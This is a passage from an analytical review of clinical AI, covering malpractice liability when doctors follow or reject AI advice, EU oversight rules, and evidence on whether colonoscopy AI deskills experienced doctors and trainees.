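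Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following non-standard advice from an AI. These results suggest that following it would not hurt them much. Tacconelli and colleagues go further and call accepting and rejecting such advice statistically equivalent, but their test counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalence. That margin is about 0.8 points for the Americans, nearly twice the effect of the AI agreeing with the doctor's decision.

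The ratings are also milder than the verdicts in the radiology experiments. Even the doctor who gave a non-standard dose against the AI's advice scored above the midpoint of the scale in every group. People may be harder on the radiologist because choosing a dose is a matter of judgement, while a bleed is either on the scan or not. The German physicians all came from four university hospitals and may not think like the experts whom courts usually appoint.

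Judging by these experiments, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to go along with the AI. Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and examinations mainly to protect themselves. If the German radiologists had accepted all 2,233 safety-net alerts instead of 1,077, they would have sent up to 1,156 more scans to a consensus conference, most of them from healthy women. Fear of blame could thus lead to the same errors of commission as automation bias, even when the doctor knows that the software is probably wrong. This is still a prediction, because the experiments tested members of the public and would-be experts, not how radiologists respond to the risk of a lawsuit.

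### Lawsuits and complaints

Experts interviewed for *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) said there are few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in a field such as radiology. The article describes a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer can therefore use a doctor's supervision, which is meant to protect patients, to avoid liability.

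In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible if they require physicians to use a product. This is to be expected from a group that represents physicians, but some of its examples are persuasive. A triage system may misjudge how urgent a case is without the doctor knowing, or recommend a treatment based on incomplete laboratory results. Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says courts are increasingly holding the companies that build and deploy AI responsible for what it does.

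In England a judge decides negligence claims without a jury, so the mock-juror experiments apply less directly. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for harm from AI. A commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), concludes that the ordinary *Bolam* test still applies. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did as proper practice. Overruling software that turns out to be right is therefore not negligent in itself. But proper practice can change. Once most radiologists use such software, one who ignores an AI alert without looking at the spot it marks may find few colleagues to defend her.

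An NHS doctor is also unlikely to pay the damages. Hospital trusts keep their duty to patients when they hand part of the care to someone else, and Clyde & Co expect the same to apply when trusts use AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, says its schemes cover care that involves AI. But New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, that clinicians could end up with all the legal responsibility for a defective system. The society says the law does not clearly treat AI systems as products, which makes it harder to sue their developers under product liability law.

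Insurance doesn't protect a doctor's licence. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, received its first complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025, according to HSJ (2026), a health service magazine. It received eight that year, each about a different doctor, and six more about five doctors in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two, one of which it has since closed. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026, and took one of the five to a full investigation.

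These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of complaints the General Medical Council receives every year, and they cover any use of AI, not just diagnosis. But the council says in its guidance that doctors "are responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". Many radiologists expect the same. In the survey by Zanardo and colleagues, 45% of respondents thought radiologists alone would be legally responsible for the results of AI systems, 37% thought the responsibility would be shared, and 12% thought it would fall on developers.

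Researchers at Johns Hopkins University argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that people unfairly blame physicians for errors made with AI. People hold the human operator responsible because she seems to control the technology, the researchers wrote, and consistently consider physicians more liable than vendors, hospitals or regulators. A radiologist has less control than people assume if she did not choose the software, can't see how it reached its score and has 30 seconds for the scan.

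### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to give the person overseeing an AI system more control over it. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI in medical devices that need outside certification before sale. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

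Article 14 applies to manufacturers. A separate article requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for checking a case or specifies how many of the software's errors an overseer should be able to catch.

The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028. Hospitals are already using diagnostic AI, though the duties do not yet apply to it.

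Making doctors aware of automation bias may achieve little. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, errors planted in ChatGPT's advice misled physicians despite their AI training. A warning could even make a doctor's legal position worse if a court took it as proof that she knew the risk and followed the software anyway.

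## Whether experienced doctors lose skills they hand to AI

Doctors can catch an AI's mistakes, or work without it, only if they can still do the task themselves. Nearly all the direct evidence on whether regular AI use weakens that ability comes from colonoscopy, and the studies disagree. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported that experienced Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of their colonoscopies without AI once they had begun using it in others. Researchers at a Japanese hospital found no such decline over three years, and experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using the software as they had before they started.

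According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians in a June 2026 US survey feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### How unaided performance could fall

The simplest explanation is lack of practice. Clinicians who delegate a task get fewer chances to repeat it and correct themselves, and the skill then weakens, according to the account summarised in *Ontological deskilling* (2026). The clearest example comes from outside medicine. Scientific American describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

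AI could also change how doctors visually search for disease. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. Breast radiologists also looked at less of each mammogram when they had AI. Doctors used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may keep searching that way without AI, but both experiments tracked eye movements with the AI on, so they can't show whether the habit persists.

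Alternatively, doctors may keep their ability but try less hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes randomized experiments in mathematics and reading in which people gave up sooner and did worse when working unaided right after brief help from AI. Brief help is unlikely to destroy a skill, so the participants had probably become less willing to persist.

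Researchers could tell these explanations apart, because each predicts something different:

| Explanation | How soon the decline would appear | Signs when the AI is off | If the AI went away for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less practice | Over months or years | Poor results even when the doctor tries hard | Slow recovery |
| Changed search | Over weeks, as the habit forms | The doctor's eyes cover less of the screen | Recovery as the old habit returns |
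| Less effort | Almost at once | Hurried inspection, but normal results in a test | Quick recovery |

Missed adenomas are clearly a result of deskilling, in the sense of a lost ability, only when the cause is lack of practice. A miss caused by lack of effort is just as bad for the patient, but a hospital would need a different remedy.

### The Polish study

The four Polish centres took part in a trial of AI for colonoscopy. They introduced the software in November and December 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software was introduced, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. The 19 doctors had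 each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate (ADR) | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) | 25.3% (186) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 | |

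The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

A lasting fall of that size could matter to patients. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes a Dutch analysis of more than 420,000 colonoscopies, in which researchers divided doctors into five groups by ADR. More than four years after the colonoscopy, patients of doctors in the four lower groups had roughly two to three times the risk of bowel cancer of patients whose doctors were in the top group.

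The fall was very uneven across the Polish centres:

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors at centres with low rates had less room to get worse. They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but not why the average fell, unless the first period happened to be a good one at several centres at once.

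The fall was also larger among female doctors. The five women's ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. It's hard to see why AI would erode women's skills five times as much. Perhaps the women worked mainly at the centres with the largest falls. With so few centres, a local change at one or two could produce much of the overall result.

### What else changed that winter

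The patients differed slightly between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which by the study's figures should have raised the ADR by about half a point, because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the ADR. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so age alone could explain a six-point fall only if the share of patients aged 60 or over had dropped by about 29 percentage points. A drop that large is unlikely when the median age fell by only three years.

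Age and sex therefore account for little, and the statistical model adjusted for both. It couldn't adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy in the 37% of patients for whom this was unrecorded. The two periods also fell in different seasons.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tiredness or a fuller schedule could also have lowered detection. He points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382.

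The doctors may not have been much busier, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free slots for patients on their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so it left out the screening work that had filled those slots. The suspension gives more reason to worry that the mix of patients changed, because people who have spent months on a waiting list may differ from those who got a colonoscopy promptly.

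There is also a little evidence against tiredness as an explanation. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference poster from Montreal, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their place in the doctor's day. Without AI, the ADR was 39.4% in the first three procedures and 40.9% in later ones. With AI, it fell from 49.9% to 39.9%. These results only concern tiredness within a day, so they can't rule out the effect of several heavy months.

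In the Polish study, the ADR with the AI on was 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had any AI, although that difference could be chance (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). The doctors may have become so much less careful that the software could not make up for it. Or the patients examined that winter may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate whether the AI was on or off. A trial that the study cites found that this product raises ADR by about 20% in relative terms. If so, doctors who reach 25.3% with AI would be expected to find adenomas in about 21% of the same patients without it, close to the 22.4% they did find with the AI off.

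The lack of a significant decline in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced lesions is only weak evidence against skill loss, although *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that it is difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Advanced adenomas are larger or more abnormal growths, and doctors found so few that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half. A less attentive doctor would also tend to miss small adenomas before large ones.

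Patients in whom doctors found any adenomas had an average of 1.91 each before the AI arrived and 1.92 afterwards. If doctors had been overlooking more adenomas, they should also have found fewer in the patients who had several. The unchanged average therefore fits the critics' explanation, a change of patients, slightly better than a loss of skill, but its margin of error, about 0.35 either way, is too wide to decide between them.

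The doctors could see whether the AI was on, so some may have made less effort on days without it. The researchers could not check whether doctors were hurrying on those days, because the records did not include withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors had also kept practising without AI, doing 648 colonoscopies without it in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The 648 leaves out any done among the first hundred colonoscopies at each centre, which the study excluded. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors seem much more likely to have changed their habits or made less effort than to have forgotten their skills.

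### Letters to the journal

*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which published the study, later printed three letters about it. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist might stop scanning every frame for polyps and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining, including its blind spots. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

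In Poland, doctors working with AI found adenomas less often than they had alone, whereas reallocation should have led them to find more. The change in patients could be hiding a benefit, but the study provides no evidence of reallocation.

In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about sessile serrated lesions, which the study had not counted. These flat growths are easily overlooked and can also turn into cancer. Levartovsky and Kopylov thought that doctors who look for the AI's marks instead of polyps risk missing lesions that the software misses. They added that current software doesn't warn doctors who have left part of the bowel unexamined or finished too quickly. In the third letter, Kyle Lam asked about less experienced doctors.

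Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only well-designed trials could establish whether the effect was real. They agreed that the harm might be greater for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also described the fall as happening after AI was withdrawn, although the doctors were still using it on other days.

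### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed colonoscopies at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the endoscopy rooms had AI, and the hospital divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The doctors worked in both, according to the group's later correspondence, so they too kept practising without AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. The study excluded patients examined by novices.

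The researchers used propensity-score matching to select, from 5,717 eligible patients, 2,356 examined with AI and 2,356 examined without it who had similar recorded characteristics. They divided the doctors into high detectors, whose ADR had been at least 25% before AI was introduced, and low detectors, whose ADR had been lower. Both groups improved when they used AI. When they worked without it, the high detectors maintained a higher ADR, and the low detectors showed no significant change.

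The study tracked performance over time with cumulative summation, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score instead of comparing two averages. In one common version, the researcher sets a target, say an ADR of 25%. Each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the score, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 colonoscopies ends with a score of zero (25 × 0.75 − 75 × 0.25 = 0). If she finds them in 30, the score rises by 5, and if she finds them in 20, it falls by 5. On a graph, a rising line means that her detection rate is above the target, and a bend in the line shows roughly when her performance changed.

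A cumulative chart of a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) against a target suits this question well, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline. But a rising line doesn't by itself rule out deskilling, which can show up as a change in slope. If the target is 25% and a doctor's ADR falls from 40% to 34%, the line still rises, but by 9 points per 100 colonoscopies instead of 15.

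The method also needs a lot of procedures, although *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls it independent of sample size. The study includes about 44 matched colonoscopies without AI per doctor over three years. Over that many, a six-point fall in ADR would lower a doctor's score by about 2.6, and chance alone often moves it that much. The study therefore provides some evidence about its two groups of doctors but very little about individuals.

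The editorial calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but notes that it covered a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss caused by AI. The editorial wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced.

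Henry and East (2026) drew a very different lesson from the Japanese data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter the journal published in February. They noted that doctors in the rooms without AI had found more large adenomas, more high-grade adenomas and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention away from dangerous growths to trivial ones of 1 to 5 mm.

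In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese group confirmed the difference but thought it came from patient differences that matching had not removed. The high-grade adenomas averaged 10.3 mm across and the cancers 20.6 mm, so doctors would be unlikely to miss them with or without AI. The overall rate of advanced growths was similar, at 4.1% with AI and 4.7% without it.

The reply's figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports 79 high-grade adenomas (4.6%) without AI and 72 (3.0%) with it. But with 2,356 patients in each group, 79 would be 3.4%, and the difference would nearly disappear. The 31 cancers found without AI would be 1.3% rather than 1.8%, compared with 16 (0.7%) with AI. Doctors would still have found about twice as many cancers without AI, and that difference would probably not be due to chance.

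The group's explanation is plausible, because a two-centimetre cancer is hard to overlook. But if sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, their larger number of growths may also have helped keep the unassisted detection rate up. The Japanese result is reassuring but, like the Polish one, depends on which patients were examined when.

### After the software was taken away

A newer trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

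The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes a fall as steep as the Polish one, but it allows for a drop of about five points. Three of the six did better at the end than at the beginning and three did worse. (The other seven doctors, who had less experience, showed no lasting loss either.)

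Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Reduced effort or a temporary habit would explain that better than a lost skill would.

The trial wasn't a strong test, however. AI had made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it, so perhaps they paid it little attention and never came to rely on it. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a loss of skill limited to finding smaller ones. Like the other two studies, it had no parallel group of doctors who never used AI.

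There is hardly any direct evidence from other specialties. Sánchez searched for research on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI and found only the Polish study, though the Japanese and Norwegian studies should be counted too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for professionals who perform ultrasound scans, reports no direct evidence of deskilling among them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed specialists in lung procedures about the risks they perceive, which can't show whether anyone has lost a skill.

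Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI breast-screening trial alternated between reading mammograms with and without AI for more than a year and a half. Researchers could test for a loss of skill by checking whether the radiologists' sensitivity without AI fell over that time.

Budzyń and colleagues want randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work one period with AI and one without, in random order. Such a trial would be most informative if it also recorded withdrawal time and eye movements, and tested every doctor without AI at the end.

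### How much AI helps in colonoscopy

The early trials were very encouraging. In the best known, a 685-patient trial by Alessandro Repici and colleagues in 2020, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose by 14 percentage points with AI. Later trials have usually found smaller gains. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials, ADR was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. In trials where patients had two colonoscopies in a row, the first missed 16.1% of adenomas with AI and 35.3% without it. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients, found relative gains of 15% to 26% for three leading products.

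Experienced doctors in ordinary practice sometimes gain much less from AI. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial of 914 patients published in 2026, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The ten doctors had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026). The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 8. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, also found no significant rise in ADR among experienced doctors, although those with AI found 58% more sessile serrated lesions.

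Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their result might explain part of the benefit seen in the trials. If doctors who use AI on some days become worse on the days without it, a trial that compares the two will overstate AI's benefit. In their data, AI appeared to raise the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the doctors' rate had been 28.4% before AI was introduced.

*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a much larger study that avoids this problem. The US Veterans Health Administration randomly chose which of its hospitals received the software, then compared 42 that did with 97 that did not. Doctors in the comparison group had no AI on any day, so it could not have deskilled them. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with the software and fell from 51.8%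 to 51.1% at the others. Doctors with the software improved whether their earlier ADR had been high or low.

The researchers counted all colonoscopies after the software arrived, whether or not the doctor had switched it on. About three-quarters of the doctors surveyed said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance procedures. If they became worse at procedures without the software, the result already includes that loss, and the hospitals were still nearly five points ahead of the comparison group.

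No one yet knows how many cancers this will prevent. The American study found no significant difference in cancers detected and had no data on advanced adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese trial, found a significant gain in only one subgroup, mostly from tiny adenomas. AI also leads doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. These are usually harmless, so removing them adds cost and worry without preventing cancer.

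### Whether it matters if the skills go

Perhaps doctors should let some skills go. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, makes this case with an example from his own field. When surgeons began operating through small cuts with a camera (laparoscopic surgery), and later with robots, he feared that younger colleagues would be helpless if something went wrong, because "they don't know how to open the abdomen". Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

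Other doctors compare AI with more familiar tools. In *Reply to Lei et al*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) accept that calculators may have weakened our arithmetic, but think the trade was worthwhile because people can now spend their time on harder problems. They make an exception for life-critical skills such as resuscitation. Jason Dominitz, who led the American study, compares the software to the blind-spot indicators on cars. Drivers may come to depend on them and have more accidents when they fail, but the indicators may also prevent accidents.

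The usual objection is that the AI will sometimes be unavailable. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack or a computer failure could leave doctors performing worse than they did before they had AI. This matters more when the task is urgent. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies for a day or two while someone repairs the software, but a radiologist must immediately read the brain scan of a patient who may be bleeding.

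A more serious objection is that doctors need their own skills to oversee the AI, even if it never breaks down. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes unaided competence as the skill on which safe oversight depends, because without it people can't recognise when the AI is wrong. Bainbridge made much the same point about process plants in 1983. A hospital overestimates its protection if it relies on a doctor to catch the AI's errors while her ability to do so fades.

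The comparison with laparoscopic surgery doesn't resolve this. A surgeon who operates through small cuts still performs the operation and usually sees the bleeding when something goes wrong. A doctor who misses an adenoma because the software did not mark it gets no such sign. Chehade's younger colleagues could also do without the old skill because laparoscopic surgery could by then be used in most of the emergencies that once required it. The equivalent in colonoscopy would be software that very rarely missed anything a careful doctor would have found, and there would then be little reason to ask a doctor to check its marks.

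Colonoscopy software is not in that position, partly because it can only mark what the camera shows. The doctor still has to steer the camera, clean the bowel lining and look behind its folds. If AI frees her to do those things more thoroughly, losing some skill at spotting polyps in plain view could be a fair trade. But it is a bad trade when the software fails to mark a growth on the screen, because only she can then notice it.

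## Whether trainees still learn to diagnose

Doctors learn to diagnose mainly by working through many cases. On each one, the trainee examines the patient or the scan, commits to an answer, finds out whether it was right and works out what she overlooked. Over the years she builds illness scripts, which Sánchez describes as mental summaries that link a disease to its causes, its symptoms and the people likely to get it. She can then recognise common diseases almost at once and save slower reasoning for patients who don't fit a script.

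If the AI answers before the trainee has committed to a diagnosis, she gets no practice at producing one and has no mistake of her own to correct. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on.

The same software could help a great deal after a trainee has made her own diagnosis, when she needs to know whether she was right. A junior doctor who sends a patient home may never learn what the illness was, and a senior colleague has time to review only some of her cases. Software can comment on every case within seconds. Its effect on her learning therefore depends greatly on whether she sees its answer before or after giving her own.

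AI may also change which cases trainees see. If a clinic lets software clear low-risk scans without a doctor's review, its trainees miss many of the normal scans from which beginners learn what healthy tissue looks like.

### Learning nothing, or learning the AI's mistakes

*AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on dental training, uses "never-skilling" only for students who graduate unable to reason independently because they kept relying on AI to reason for them. The term doesn't cover students who dislike AI or write poor prompts. The commentary blames the school more than the student, because the school let her advance without checking what she could do alone.

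A trainee can also learn something false. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) calls this risk misskilling and lists it alongside never-skilling. If mammography software regularly overlooks one type of tumour, a trainee who assumes its marks are correct will learn that such tumours are normal tissue. With the AI off, a never-skilled doctor would struggle with most cases, and a supervisor would soon notice. A misskilled doctor would be harder to spot because she would do well on most cases. She would fail on the ones the software also gets wrong, where patients most need her to disagree with it.

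Ong and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients. Some worked without AI, some saw correct explanations from an LLM, and some saw explanations that were plausible but wrong. The correct explanations did not improve the students' accuracy, and the wrong ones reduced it below that of students without AI. Students who read the wrong explanations also tended to feel confident whether or not their answers were right.

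The students could see the explanations while they answered, so this is evidence of automation bias in beginners. The researchers would have to test the same students later without the explanations to find out whether the errors persisted.

### Trainees working with the AI on

Several randomized trials have tested AI with colonoscopy trainees, but they measured how well the trainees did while using it. *Effect of Real‐Time Computer‐Aided Polyp Detection System (ENDOAID) on Adenoma Detection*, by Lau, Ho and colleagues, compared colonoscopies with and without computer-aided detection by 22 trainees in Hong Kong, each of whom had done fewer than 500 procedures. The trainees found at least one adenoma in 57.5% of 386 patients with AI and in 44.5% of 380 without it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* (Ho, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the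 same researchers. Trainees who had done fewer than 200 procedures gained the most. The review gives the overall relative increase as 41%, but the two rates imply 29%. It describes no later test of these trainees with the AI off.

Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, studied six Japanese trainees who had each done at most 20 colonoscopies. The researchers randomly assigned 231 patients to an examination with or without AI, and an expert then inspected the same parts of the bowel to see what the trainee had missed. The trainees' adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 58.4% with AI and 61.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But they missed 25.6% of the adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it.

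The lower miss rate with AI may be partly due to which patients ended up in which group. Trainees found an average of 1.4 adenomas per patient in both groups. The miss rates differed because the experts found 2.3 per patient in the group without AI and only 1.9 in the group with AI.

The trial also can't show what the trainees learned. The same six trainees worked in both groups, so anything they learned from using AI, good or bad, would also have affected their colonoscopies without it. The trial had no later period without AI and no group of trainees who had never used it. The experts gave trainees slightly higher marks for identifying abnormalities when the AI was on (2.26 out of 4, compared with 2.07), but the experts knew when it was on.

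Good assisted results could hide a lack of skill. Ho and colleagues describe a Chinese trial in which novices with no colonoscopy experience missed 18.8% of adenomas with AI and 43.7% without it. Experts working without AI missed 27.0%. A supervisor who saw only the assisted figure might think these novices were ready to work alone.

A 2025 study of radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) by Oettl and colleagues, published in *Insights into Imaging*, leaves the same question open. Residents who used AI to score lung disease on chest X-rays made significantly fewer errors, and their agreement with one another was 22% higher. They also stayed alert to the software's mistakes. Oettl and colleagues count this as upskilling, but residents who only relied on good software would also perform better while using it.

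*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial, again compared people who had AI with people who didn't. The students with an LLM diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both the students without one and the LLM alone. The physicians in the earlier trials of written cases did not do better than the LLM alone.

### Trainees tested with the AI off

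The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues did measure how doctors performed after AI was removed. It followed seven doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, as well as experienced ones. The table shows how often these seven found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The second row, calculated from the trial's figures for each doctor, covers the four who did more than 80 colonoscopies in the last phase.

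| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Four with enough later cases | 37.5% (142 of 379) | 44.5% (178 of 400) | 38.8% (163 of 420) |

AI helped these doctors while it was on, but most of the gain disappeared once it was turned off. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% may not reflect learning, because it was partly due to a change in who did the colonoscopies. The three doctors missing from the second row had found polyps less often from the start, and they did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. An analysis that allowed for such differences between doctors gave an odds ratio of 1.03 for the last phase compared with the first (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), which is close to no change but compatible with a moderate gain or loss. It did not adjust for differences between patients,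 who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences would tend to raise the number of patients with polyps, so they could be hiding a small loss of skill.

It's unclear whether "no change" is good news. The first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and inexperienced doctors would ideally improve in that time. AI may have held them back, or they may have had little left to learn about spotting polyps. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' ADR stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies.

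All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. The trial therefore tested whether partly trained doctors lose skill, and it provides little evidence about people who learn with AI from their first day.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies to finish training. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did after training, with the AI off.

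The doctors who trained with AI did better than those who trained without it, the opposite of what we would expect if AI caused never-skilling. They found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and flat sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully, although the inspection time was missing for 38% of the colonoscopies.

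This is the most encouraging result for AI in training, but it comes from only six doctors. The study gives a confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points for the difference in ADR, calculated as if it made no difference which doctor performed each of the 6,000 colonoscopies. But ADR varies widely between doctors, and the study cites a range of 14% to 36% among trainees. The study also did not randomly assign the six to their training, so the AI group may have had better doctors or better teachers. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

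### What a trial of software engineers adds

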